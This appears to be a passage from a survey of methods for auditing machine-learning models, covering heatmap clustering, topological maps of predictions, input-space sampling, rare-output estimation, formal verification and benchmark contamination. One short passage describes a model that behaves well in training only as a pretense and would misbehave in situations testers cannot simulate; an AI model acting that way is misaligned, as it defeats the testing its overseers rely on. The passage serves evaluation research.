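The calculation of μ uses only positive relevance. If a box covers 2,000 of an image's 10,000 pixels and receives 60% of the relevance, μ is (0.4 / 8,000) ÷ (0.6 / 2,000), or about 0.17. If the box receives only 10%, μ is 2.25. The Fisher vector classifier had a higher μ than the network for most classes. But the network's μ for aeroplanes was low, so μ would not have revealed the padding. An average over a whole class can hide a strategy that matters for a small part of it, which is easier to see after clustering.

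Averages work better for following one feature over time. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks to play the video game Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They saved each network 200 times during training and computed heatmaps for the same recorded frames each time. The ball became important first and the paddle slightly later. After about 40 to 50 rounds of training, relevance began to rise at the sides of the wall, where the networks were learning to dig tunnels. A ball that gets through a tunnel bounces above the bricks and scores many points without touching the paddle.

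### Brain scans without the skull

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, averaged and clustered heatmaps to study another effect of preparing images. Researchers often use software to remove the skull from brain scans before training a network on them. The study used 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people without it. It kept all of each person's scans in the same part of the data.

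Networks trained on the full scans had an average accuracy of 71.1%. Removing the skull from the scans raised this to 81.6%. The researchers then converted the skull-stripped scans to pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps the shape of the brain. New networks trained on these images reached between 78.1% and 81.6%, depending on the brightness threshold, so the shades of grey had evidently added very little to the accuracy.

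This shows that a network can do well from shape alone, but it doesn't prove that the networks trained on grey scans also used only shape. To investigate that, Tinauer and colleagues compared the heatmaps. Heatmaps from the black-and-white, skull-stripped scans correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with those from the grey skull-stripped scans, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 for the various versions of the full scans. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because the area outside the brain is blank in both kinds of skull-stripped image and gets no relevance.

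Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks used the outline produced by the skull-stripping software as a shortcut. This may be right, but Alzheimer's disease also shrinks the brain, and the researchers chose their brightness thresholds to preserve signs of this shrinkage. A network that relies on the outline could therefore be using a real symptom, a quirk of the software or both. The heatmaps show where the relevant pixels are, but can't distinguish between these explanations.

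### Eight images out of 400

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) argues that SpRAy fills a gap between local and global explanations. Many global methods measure the effect of a feature someone has already thought of. Local methods can reveal an unexpected feature, but only if an observant person reads enough heatmaps. Early uses of SpRAy took a lot of manual work and mostly involved datasets of hundreds of images, so Anders and colleagues extended it to the much larger ImageNet. They also developed ways to make a network less sensitive to a known shortcut.

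They point out that natural shortcuts are harder to detect than backdoors, which are patterns that an attacker plants in the training data along with false labels. A backdoor has to override the real content of the image. A source tag on a horse photo has a weaker influence because the classifier can also use the horse itself.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They wanted to sort training images by whether they contained a misleading feature, because many repair methods need this information. SpRAy does this well in an easy case, where half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset are red and all the other digits are white. The heatmaps for the zeros then form two clear clusters, one for colour and one for shape.

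Most of the study's datasets had only 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In one version of these datasets, the misleading feature had one value in 98% of one class and the opposite value in 98% of the other, so only eight of the 400 training images in each class broke the pattern, whereas the source tags were on about a fifth of the horse images. SpRAy struggled with such small groups of exceptions and with complex features. For example, one task was to recognise blond hair in a dataset where nearly all the blond people were women. A network might recognise women by their hairstyle, make-up, eyebrows or chin, so the heatmaps would not all highlight the same area.

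Delzer and Bender suggest clustering the relevance from a deeper layer of the network instead of from the pixels. This can separate features that occupy the same place in the image, such as colour and texture. But people can't read the resulting maps as pictures, so they must infer what a cluster means from the images in it. Small groups also make it hard to check a repair. With only two validation images in a group, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

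### Splitting and merging predictions

*Topological structure of complex predictions* (Liu, Dey and Gleich, 2022) uses graph-based topological data analysis to draw a map from a model's predictions. The method takes the model's probabilities for every input and a graph that links related inputs. The graph can link shop products that people buy together, for example, or link each photograph to the five with the most similar embeddings.

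The method first smooths the probabilities, so that linked inputs don't differ too sharply. In each round, an input's new value is

(1 − α) × its original probability + α × the average of its neighbours' current values

With α = 0.5, a husky whose probability of "wolf" is 0.9 and whose neighbours average 0.3 gets 0.6. After five or ten rounds, the method rescales each class's values to run from 0 to 1.

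The method then splits the inputs into groups by finding the class whose values vary most and cutting their range in half, with a small overlap. If the class is "wolf" and the overlap is 10%, one half runs from 0 to 0.55 and the other from 0.5 to 1, so a husky at 0.52 belongs to both. Each half then separates into pieces that have no links between them. Wolves in snow and wolves in zoos can therefore end up in different pieces even if the network is equally sure about both. The method splits each piece again in the same way, using whichever class now varies most, until the pieces are small enough or their predictions hardly vary.

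Finally, the method merges any tiny piece with the linked piece whose predictions are most similar. Each remaining piece becomes a dot on the map, drawn as a pie chart of its predictions. A line joins two dots if their pieces share an input, which is possible only because the pieces overlap. If a few dots are still cut off from the rest, the method adds a line to the most similar dot nearby.

An older method called Mapper divides the range of every class into bins at the same time. With ten classes and ten bins for each, there are ten billion combinations, and most will contain one image or none. When Liu and colleagues tried Mapper on about 13,400 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, roughly 28% ended up in tiny fragments or were counted as noise.

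### Estimating errors from the map

The map can also estimate which predictions are wrong without knowing the right answers. Each training example starts with its own label, and the labels spread along the links within the map for 10 or 20 rounds. The estimated error for an input is

e = 1 − share of the labels reaching it that match its prediction

Suppose a network predicts "wolf" for a photograph, but the "husky" labels that reach it carry three times as much weight as the "wolf" labels. The predicted label has 25% of the total weight, so the estimated error is 0.75.

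Liu and colleagues first tested this on a toy dataset of 1,000 points in a spiral, divided into three classes, with 100 points for training. They measured the result by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong predictions score 0.9 and 0.4 and three right ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong prediction scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

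The map's estimated error had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the usual alternative, the model's own uncertainty (one minus the probability of the predicted class). A model can be very confident about a point even when the nearest training examples have a different label, and the map identifies some of these cases. AUC measures only the ranking, so a high value doesn't mean that half of the predictions with an estimated error of 0.5 are wrong.

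### Cars labelled "cassette player"

Every dot on the map represents a list of inputs, so an analyst can go from an odd-looking region back to single images. Liu and colleagues mapped photographs from ten ImageNet classes and looked through the region where ResNet-50 mostly predicted "gas pump". They found seven pictures of cars there with the label "cassette player". They suspect that the pictures came from advertisements for used cars that listed a cassette player among the features.

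Looking through the network's errors would probably not have revealed this. Liu and colleagues retrained its last layer 100 times, and on average only 1.3 of the seven images counted as errors, because the network usually reproduced their wrong label. But in 74 of the 100 maps, all seven lay close together next to images of another class, and in the other 26 at least four did. None of 10,000 random sets of seven images met the same criteria. The pattern is stable, but the researchers chose the criteria after they had found the cars, so we can't tell how often an analyst would notice them.

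A test on chest X-rays gives a better idea of how well the map finds wrong labels. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. Experts had later reviewed 810 of the test images and found that 222 had the wrong label for normal or abnormal. Liu and colleagues looked for conflicts between the map and the labels. For example, if the map estimates a prediction's error at 0.1 but the prediction doesn't match the label, the label is suspect. They flagged 265 images this way, and the experts' review confirmed that 138 had wrong labels, a precision of 52% and a recall of 62%. Checking 265 images at random would have found about 73 wrong labels, roughly half as many.

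### Routers and networking products

On other data, the map revealed that some of the categories themselves overlapped. Liu and colleagues trained a network to sort 39,747 Amazon products into ten categories, using reviews and data on which products people buy or view together. On the map, "Routers" overlapped with "Networking Products", and part of "Data Storage" overlapped with "Computer Components", with modems, wireless access points and internal hard drives among the products in the overlaps. A router is a networking product and an internal drive is a computer component, so no network could separate these categories reliably.

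The way the researchers assigned the labels may have contributed to these overlaps. If a product belonged to several of the ten categories, they used the most general one, so a router that Amazon also listed under networking products became a "Networking Product". But they found the same overlaps in other researchers' earlier version of the dataset. A second type of network had trouble with the same products, which supports their view that better labels would help more than a better algorithm.

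The same approach can compare two networks on one map. Liu and colleagues combined predictions for 1.3 million ImageNet photographs from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the more accurate ResNet-50. Drawing the map took about seven hours. Unlike overall accuracy scores, it showed which pictures of screwdrivers the two networks handled differently. Both did well if the handle and tip were clearly visible, but AlexNet often failed when the picture showed only one end or a person using the tool.

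### Harmful variants of a gene

Some variants of the BRCA1 gene greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Liu and colleagues took 23,376 records of BRCA1 variants from ClinVar, a public database, and trained a simple classifier on half of them to predict which variants were harmful. The classifier's inputs came from a large network that predicts gene activity from DNA.

The map's error estimate had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.66 for the classifier's own uncertainty. The researchers then reversed each prediction whose estimated error exceeded the classifier's probability for it. This raised accuracy on the test records from 78% to 86%, so the map was using information from neighbouring variants that the classifier had missed.

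The map also suggested a reason for some of the predictions. In one stretch of the protein, about 17 amino acids long, the model predicted that some variants were harmful and others were not. Liu and colleagues checked the individual records and found that the harmless predictions were all for changes to a single letter of DNA, while the harmful ones were for insertions, deletions and duplications. The difference makes biological sense, because these larger changes can disrupt how the rest of the gene is read. It also held in the rest of the data. Insertions, deletions and similar changes made up 3,986 of the 5,492 variants predicted to be harmful (73%), but only 1,338 of the 17,546 others (8%).

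Liu and colleagues are less convincing on why some error estimates were badly wrong. This happened for 2,031 records, spread over 771 dots on the map. Of these dots, 662 (86%) contained at least one record with an insignificant or conflicting result, which they take as a sign that unreliable labels caused the bad estimates. To judge this, we would also need to know how many of the other dots contain such a record. If the share is also 86%, the figure doesn't support their explanation.

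### What shapes the picture

Both kinds of map depend on how they measure similarity. SpRAy, as Lapuschkin and colleagues used it, compares heatmaps square by square, so heatmaps that highlight a shortcut in the same place form a clear group. Those that highlighted the source tag formed two groups, one for each photograph format. If the tag's position had varied from image to image, they might have formed no group.

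When its links come from the embeddings of the network under study, the map of predictions has the same weakness as the nearest-neighbour check described earlier. Its error estimate can miss mistakes caused by a shortcut, such as using snow to identify wolves. If the network places a husky in snow among wolves in snow, nearly all the labels that reach the husky will be "wolf", and the estimated error will be close to zero even though the prediction is wrong.

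The analyst also has to choose settings. SpRAy gave similar results on PASCAL VOC with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50. Graph-based topological analysis has eight settings, and the most important are the size at which splitting stops and the amount of overlap. On the Amazon data, the same categories overlapped when Liu and colleagues stopped splitting at 100 or 200 products, or used overlaps from 0.5% to 1.5%. With a much larger overlap, different classes merged and some parts of the map became too big to draw. The researchers adjusted the settings by hand while looking at the results, and say that choosing them automatically is an open problem. An analyst who adjusts settings until the picture makes sense may only confirm what they already believed, so it is worth checking that a pattern also appears under other reasonable settings.

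Even with good settings, a person has to interpret the picture, and people may disagree, as they did about the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. Some discoveries need little interpretation, since anyone can see that a car is not a cassette player. It is harder to be sure that a network relies on the edge of an image or the outline of a brain. Lapuschkin and colleagues could make a good case that a network relied on the padding only because they replaced it and measured how the scores changed.

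## Sampling inputs beyond the test set

A map of a dataset shows only how a network treats the inputs in that dataset. To learn how the network treats other inputs, an analyst needs to test new ones, and can test every possible input if there are few enough. A computer can easily get through all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels, but it could never get through all 256⁷⁸⁴ greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels.

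A random sample of images is almost entirely noise. If every pixel gets a random brightness from 0 to 255, bright and dark pixels cancel out, and the average brightness of the image falls between 120 and 135 more than 99% of the time. The handwritten digits in MNIST are mostly black and average about 33. If a digit needs 500 particular background pixels to be in the darkest tenth of the range, a random image has one chance in 10⁵⁰⁰ of meeting even that condition.

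### Counting the images behind each output

Liu and colleagues get around this by spreading their samples evenly over the network's outputs instead of its inputs. They want to know the output distribution, which is the number of possible inputs that receive each output value z:

ρ(z) = number of inputs x for which f(x) = z

In practice they divide the outputs into bins one logit wide and count the inputs in each bin.

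A network that counts the white pixels in a four-pixel black-and-white image has 16 possible inputs. The numbers of images that give outputs 0 to 4 are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Random sampling finds the all-white image once in 16 tries on average. With 784 pixels, the all-white image would be one of 2⁷⁸⁴, and random sampling would almost certainly never find it.

The Wang–Landau algorithm comes from physics, where it counts a system's arrangements at each energy level. Here it starts from one image and repeatedly changes it, keeping two values for each output bin. S is a running estimate of the logarithm of the number of images in the bin, and H is the number of recent visits to the bin. Both start at zero.

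1. Propose a small change to the current image and run the network on the result.
2. Move to the new image with probability min(1, e^(S(old) − S(new))). Otherwise stay.
3. For the bin of the current image, add a fixed amount to S and add 1 to H.
4. When H is roughly even across the bins, halve the amount added to S, reset H to zero and start another round.

Every visit to a bin raises its S and makes the sampler less likely to enter it again, which pushes the sampler towards outputs it has rarely visited. If S is already correct in the four-pixel example, the sampler accepts a move from one white pixel to two with probability 4/6 and always accepts the reverse. In the long run, each of the six images with two white pixels gets a sixth as many visits as the single all-white image, so all five outputs are visited equally often. Equal visits therefore suggest that S is about right, and the smaller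 additions in later rounds refine it. The final S gives the relative number of images for each output, such as six times as many with two white pixels as with four.

Changing random pixels is too slow for a real classifier, because altering one pixel of random noise still leaves random noise. Liu and colleagues use the network's gradient to find pixel changes that should move the output towards a less visited bin, and propose those changes more often. Step 2 then needs a correction, because a change and its reverse are no longer equally likely to be proposed. On the digit classifier described next, the plain algorithm ran for 60 million steps, about ten days, and explored only logits from −55 to −53. The gradient version covered −55 to 18 within two rounds.

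### A confident classifier of static

Liu and colleagues first checked the sampler on the 5 by 5 images, using a small network that told shrunken zeros from shrunken ones with 99.7% accuracy. They ran the network on all 2²⁵ images and compared the true output distribution with the sampler's estimate. The two distributions matched almost exactly after being scaled to the same peak. This is good evidence that the algorithm works on a small problem, but images with 784 pixels and 256 levels per pixel are far harder to explore, and the researchers have not proved that their combination of techniques always converges.

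They then sampled inputs to a classifier that had a test accuracy of 97.8% on full-size zeros and ones. It computes a single logit, negative for "0" and positive for "1". The test images received logits from about −20 to 12, but the great majority of possible images, which look like static, received a logit near −55. At that logit, the classifier gives "1" a probability of about 10⁻²⁴, so it labels static "0" more confidently than any real zero in the test set.

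For each range of five logits, the researchers drew 200 images, spaced 50,000 pixel changes apart to avoid near-copies. None of the hundreds they inspected showed a recognisable digit, even at the logits that real digits receive. With a sample of 200, up to about 1.5% of images could still be recognisable, though the true share is probably far smaller. So a logit of 5 is no evidence that an image shows a digit, which is a problem for methods that use a classifier's outputs to detect unfamiliar inputs.

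More of the sampled images had black backgrounds as the logit rose. Liu and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies heavily on the background, but they say this needs more experiments.

The counts are less reliable than the pictures. Images with a logit of 18 are estimated to be e⁵⁵⁰⁰ times rarer than those near −55. This is impossible because there are only about e⁴³⁴⁷ images in total, so the sampler had probably not converged. It was also still converging when run on a larger network, ResNet-18, and the researchers drew no conclusions about the counts there.

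The classifier also hasn't clearly made an error. It has no "neither" option, so it must label the static as a zero or a one, and 97.8% may still be a good estimate of its accuracy on new zeros and ones.

### Asking people about the samples

OmniInput, the method in *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, combines an output distribution with human ratings to compare models on more inputs than anyone could label. For each output bin, people score a few dozen sampled inputs from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and the average score is r(z).

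For a language model, the output z is the negative log-likelihood of a text, averaged over its tokens. A low value means that the model finds the text probable, and people rate whether the text is understandable. If the model accepts every text with a value of at most λ, then

precision = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), summing over all z ≤ λ

recall is proportional to Σ r(z)ρ(z), over the same range

Suppose there are 100 times as many texts with values from 3 to 4 as from 2 to 3, and people rate 80% of the texts in the lower range as good but only 20% in the higher one. With λ = 3, the precision is 80%. With λ = 4, it is (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100) / 101, or about 21%. A plain average of the two ratings would give 50%, which is far too high because nearly all the accepted texts come from the higher range. Recall is 26 times as high with λ = 4, since the model accepts 20.8 good texts for every 0.8 it accepts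 with λ = 3.

True recall would require the total number of good texts, which nobody knows, so OmniInput gives only relative recall. Comparing two models also requires a common scale, which the texts accepted by both models provide. Suppose 10 of 50 texts sampled from the first model's range also fall within the second model's range, and 25 of 50 sampled from the second's range fall within the first's. The shared texts are then a fifth of the first model's total and half of the second's, so the first model accepts 2.5 times as many texts as the second.

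To check the method, the researchers trained a small model on sequences of eight digits whose sum is divisible by 30. There are only 10⁸ eight-digit sequences, so they could enumerate them all. The sampled ratings and counts were very close to the true values.

The results for real language models are best read as early demonstrations:

| Models | Length of text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 25 tokens | High precision for both, no clear winner |
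| GPT-2 small and medium | 100 tokens | Low precision for both, medium better |
| Llama 1 and Llama 2 (7B) | 25 tokens | Llama 1 better |

People rated only about 30 texts per bin for these models, so if the average rating in a bin is 25%, the margin of error could be as large as 15 percentage points. The researchers also had to choose a range of values to rate, because texts with very low values repeat themselves ("grocery stores, grocery stores") and texts with high ones are gibberish. The win for Llama 1 applies to values between 3.5 and 4.5, and is little evidence of which model is more useful.

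OmniInput revealed more about a sentiment classifier, a version of DistilBERT with 91% accuracy on film reviews. Many of the samples that the classifier scored as strongly positive were strings of unrelated words that included a few like "dazzling" or "refreshing". The classifier evidently relies on keywords and makes little use of grammar, which testing on real reviews can easily miss.

### Inputs that nobody would send

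The images people give a digit classifier make up a tiny part of its input space, most of which looks like static. A network could therefore handle almost all of the input space badly and still serve its users perfectly, or handle almost all of it well and still fail them.

*Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* gives two reasons for counting all inputs equally. The first is that developers who put a model online can't foresee what people will send, and without prior knowledge no input should count for more than another. The second is that test sets can carry the biases of the people who collect them or of a second model that generates them, whereas the sampler uses only the model under study.

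The second reason is the better one. Developers may not know exactly what users will send, but they know it will look more like photographs than static. Counting every input equally is also less neutral than it sounds, because the result depends on how the inputs are encoded, including the resolution of the images. If we fill a 56 by 56 image with random pixels and shrink it to 28 by 28, each new pixel is an average of four old ones, so the image is greyer than a random 28 by 28 image.

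Later work from the same group is somewhat less general. In *Model-diff*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) consider only texts to which a model gives a fairly low negative log-likelihood, because most token sequences are random and of no use for analysis. Their tool draws such texts from each of two models and measures how differently the other model scores them. On all 10⁸ sequences of eight digits, its estimates were again close to the true values.

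GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium each assigned lower probability to almost all of the other's 25-token texts than the other did. Part of this disagreement must come from the selection, since the tool picked each text because one model scored it well. A comparison with a near-copy is more informative. When the researchers added slight noise to the weights of GPT-2 small, the original assigned higher probability to nearly all of the noisy copy's texts than the copy did. The two separately trained models showed no such pattern, so the pattern might help detect a company that disguises a stolen model by adding noise.

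Another option is to specify which inputs are likely and estimate how often they lead to a certain output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, did this for small language models and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words. They estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's top choice to come next. They found the true values by running over four billion random inputs, and these were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

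The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for oversampling them. Suppose one input in a million produces the output. If we make those inputs 10,000 times as likely to be drawn, about one sample in 100 will produce it, and we count each of these as 1/10,000 of a success. The estimate is then 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. With 65,536 samples, we would get about 655 successes, while ordinary sampling would probably produce none.

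This only works if the search finds some inputs that produce the output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the same test and found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no such inputs and returned zero. Their alternative breaks the rare event into easier steps. If a tenth of the samples pass each of six thresholds leading to the target token, the probability is 0.1⁶, again one in a million. They apply this to the model's internal activations, so they don't need to find an actual text. An older method that also uses activations tends to overestimate the probability. Their estimates were less biased, but the errors varied more from token to token. An auditor who mainly wants to avoid underestimating a danger might still prefer the older method.

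All these models had at most four layers, and strings of random English words are not much like real prompts. The methods can use any input distribution that someone can write down, but nobody can do that for what people will ask a chatbot.

### Wooden tables and pink tomatoes

To find failures that matter, it may be better to build realistic inputs and search them systematically. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for models that generate images from text. The tool starts with 758 things, such as "dog" or "table", and 437 attributes, such as "wooden" or "jumping". A language model rules out implausible pairs. The tool tests each thing alone, then with one attribute, then with two, which gives about 7.4 million possible prompts.

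For each prompt, the model under test generates 25 images, and a second model that can read images answers multiple-choice questions about what they show. A prompt counts as an error slice if fewer than 80% of the answers match the request. Two shortcuts make the search affordable:

- If a prompt fails, the tool skips all the longer versions of it. A model that can't draw a dog doesn't get a test on jumping dogs.
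- A small network learns from the results so far to predict which prompts will fail, and the tool tries those first. This roughly doubled the speed at which it found failures.

Chen and colleagues applied the tool to two versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators:

| Prompts that failed | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Thing alone | 162 of 758 (21%) | 91 of 758 (12%) |
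| With one attribute | 113,418 of 134,816 (84%) | 108,111 of 150,170 (72%) |
| With two attributes | 133,850 of 303,893 (44%) | 331,740 of 889,487 (37%) |
| Total | 247,430 of 439,467 (56%) | 439,942 of 1,040,415 (42%) |

SDXL Turbo is the better model, even though it has far more error slices in total. It failed on fewer of the short prompts, so the tool tested it on many more long ones. The first row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same 758 prompts for both models. Prompts with two attributes failed less often than those with one because the tool tested them only if their shorter versions had succeeded.

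The failures are easy to understand, unlike visual static. When asked for a wooden table, SDXL Turbo often left out the table, and it drew a paper aeroplane instead of a paper helicopter. In smaller case studies of newer models, SD3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one, and Flux.1-dev rarely produced a square camera.

The totals are less reliable than the examples. People agreed with the automated judge on about 96% of things but only about 85% of attributes. If most of those disagreements were correct images that the judge rejected, a generator that always got an attribute right would score about 85% on it, barely above the 80% threshold. The 56% also doesn't estimate how often users see a bad image, because the list weights "dusty chopstick" the same as much more common requests. A single weakness, such as trouble with motion, can also produce thousands of error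 slices.

Chen and colleagues compared the failures of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a million random examples from its training data. On average, the things and attributes it drew badly were rare in the data, which suggests what data to collect next. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the model also failed on fairly common things such as badminton.

The full search of Stable Diffusion 1.5 required about 11 million images. A developer who only wants some failures to work on can stop much earlier. At the stage with two attributes, the tool found 10,000 failures after testing about 12,500 prompts.

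### What only a proof can establish

If 10,000 random 5 by 5 images produce no failure, the 0.03% limit from earlier still allows about 10,000 failures among the 34 million possible images. For 28 by 28 images, 0.03% of the input space is a 1,885-digit number of images, more than enough to include every digit anyone has ever handwritten. A uniform sample can therefore support claims about the share of all inputs that have some property, but almost none about the inputs people care about. The Wang–Landau sampler reaches rarer outputs, but if it hasn't converged, even the shares it estimates are uncertain.

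A claim that a model never does something is even harder to verify. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* describes a model that behaves well in training only as a pretense, and would misbehave only in situations that are very hard to simulate. Testers may be unable to produce the inputs that would reveal the problem, so the essay proposes studying the model's internal structure instead.

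A proof can cover every input in a small enough region of the input space. For example, the earlier wolf classifier has score = 2 × snow + snout − 1. For all photographs with snow between 0 and 0.1 and snout between 0 and 0.5, the score is at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.3. The classifier therefore never outputs "wolf" in this region, which we know without testing any of its infinitely many inputs. Formal verification programs calculate such limits layer by layer through a network. The limits become looser with each layer, so if they are too loose to prove the result, the program can split the region into smaller pieces and try again.

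*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of the art. Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property to check and a time limit. A typical region contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel. The networks ranged from transformers with two or three layers to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A program earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time.

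Even a correct proof has limits. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an input that only just satisfies a property in the proof can violate it on a real machine. A bigger limitation is that someone has to define the region mathematically. It is easy to define the set of images within 1/255 of a particular husky photograph, but nobody can define the region that contains all photographs of huskies. A proof that the prediction stays the same throughout a region also doesn't show that the prediction is right.

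Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, measure how often a property fails in a region by calling a verifier repeatedly. The verifier checks whether the region contains any violations and whether it contains any safe inputs. If it contains both, the program cuts the region in half and checks each half. In a tiny example with two input variables, each rounded to two decimal places, the program found 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, or 87.7%.

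Exact counting becomes impractical as networks grow. It took over three hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, and hadn't finished after 24 hours for networks with five inputs. Marzari and colleagues therefore developed a faster method that gives a range instead of an exact count. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. One property concerns a distant and much slower aircraft, and 34 of the networks violate it. For one of these networks, the method took four hours to show, with at least 99% confidence, that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs the property covers violate it.

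Ordinary random sampling would probably have been better for this purpose. If the true rate is 3%, 10,000 random inputs from the same region would estimate it to within about 0.4 percentage points with 99% confidence, and a network this small can process them almost instantly. But if none of the 10,000 had been a violation, only a verifier could have shown that the region contained none.

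## Detecting overfitting from single items and from score changes

People use the word overfitting for three problems. A network may do much better on its training examples than on the test set. Its developers may have tuned it to the test set by repeatedly using the same test items to choose between versions. Or the test items may have been in its training data, which is called contamination. In the first case the test score is still a fair estimate of how the network will do on similar new inputs, but in the other two it is too high.

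A list of test errors does not directly show any of these. The animal classifier from the earlier example got 400 of 10,000 test photographs wrong, but we can't tell from those errors whether its error rate on the training photographs was 0% or 4%. Tuning and contamination are even harder to detect from the list because they turn errors into correct answers.

A classifier can be tuned to the test set even if no one trains it on test images. Suppose a team trains 100 versions of the classifier, each with a true accuracy of 96%, and publishes the one with the best test score. On 10,000 images, chance typically moves each score by about 0.2 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 100 will score about 96.5%, half a point above its true accuracy.

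### No training errors at all

A network can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new inputs. A simple example is a classifier that gives every animal photograph the label of the most similar training photograph. Each training photograph is most similar to itself, so the training error is zero even if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong at random, and similar photographs always show the same animal. The classifier has memorised every wrong label, but it mislabels a new photograph only if the most similar training photograph is mislabelled, which happens about 5% of the time.

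Deep networks seem to behave somewhat like this. When Feldman and Zhang removed memorised images from the training set, accuracy fell almost entirely on the test images that resembled them. The example shows only that a perfect fit can be harmless, not why training so often finds a network of this kind. A perfect fit can also be worthless, as when Adebayo and colleagues' networks memorised shuffled labels, which contain no pattern that could help with a new image.

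The size of the gap is also a poor guide to which network is better. A network with 0% training error and 4% test error has a larger gap than one with 5% and 6%, but most people would rather use the first.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

Testers can check whether a test score is too high by building a second test set in the same way as the first. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which researchers had been using for about ten years. They drew images from the original sources and gave labellers the original instructions, producing 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

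They split the change in a classifier's error rate into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S and L_S′ are the error rates on the old and new test sets. L_D and L_D′ are the expected error rates on the populations those sets came from. The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test set, and training on test images would be an extreme case. The second is the effect of any difference between the populations, such as harder images. The third is chance, which could account for at most about one percentage point on the new ImageNet images.

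| Classifier | Test set | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network tested | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Random features (an older method) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

With a single classifier, we can't tell how much of such a drop comes from tuning and how much from harder images, so Recht and colleagues compared many classifiers from a decade of research. The later classifiers dropped less than the earlier ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If tuning were the cause, the later ones should have dropped the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the same images. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 × the old accuracy − 20.2, so ten points of progress on the old test set meant about 11 on the new one. When the researchers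 kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones. Slightly harder images therefore explain the drop better than tuning does.

The argument can't rule out tuning that raised every score by the same amount. Whether the later classifiers lost less performance also depends on whether we compare drops in accuracy or relative increases in error rate. The best CIFAR-10 network's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of random features slightly less than doubled. But the ranking was preserved, and it is the same whether classifiers are ranked by accuracy or error rate.

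Researchers later did the same for language models. GSM8K is a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, and GSM1k is a newly written imitation of it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), the largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat (43.7% to 35.7%). Llama 3 8B fell by 5.4 points and Gemma 7B by 4.3. All three drops are larger than chance would normally produce, but how much of each comes from familiarity with GSM8K is less clear. Testing a model that could not have seen either set would help, because its drop would show how much harder the new problems are.

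### Lowercase filenames

Researchers can make small changes to an existing benchmark instead of writing a new one. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, does this with 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. It changes a requirement (for example, by asking for lowercase filenames) or the starting code, and updates the tests to match. DeepSWE was itself an attempt to avoid contamination. It uses 113 original tasks commissioned for the benchmark instead of old ones from public software projects, whose solutions anyone can look up (AI Engineer, *DeepSWE*, 2026).

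*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study published in November, includes a replication with two models:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop in points | Changed ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 0.82 |

Chance is unlikely to explain these drops. Even if repeated attempts at the same task always had the same result, the 95% margins of error would be about 12 and 13 points, and the actual margins should be smaller because both versions use the same 89 tasks.

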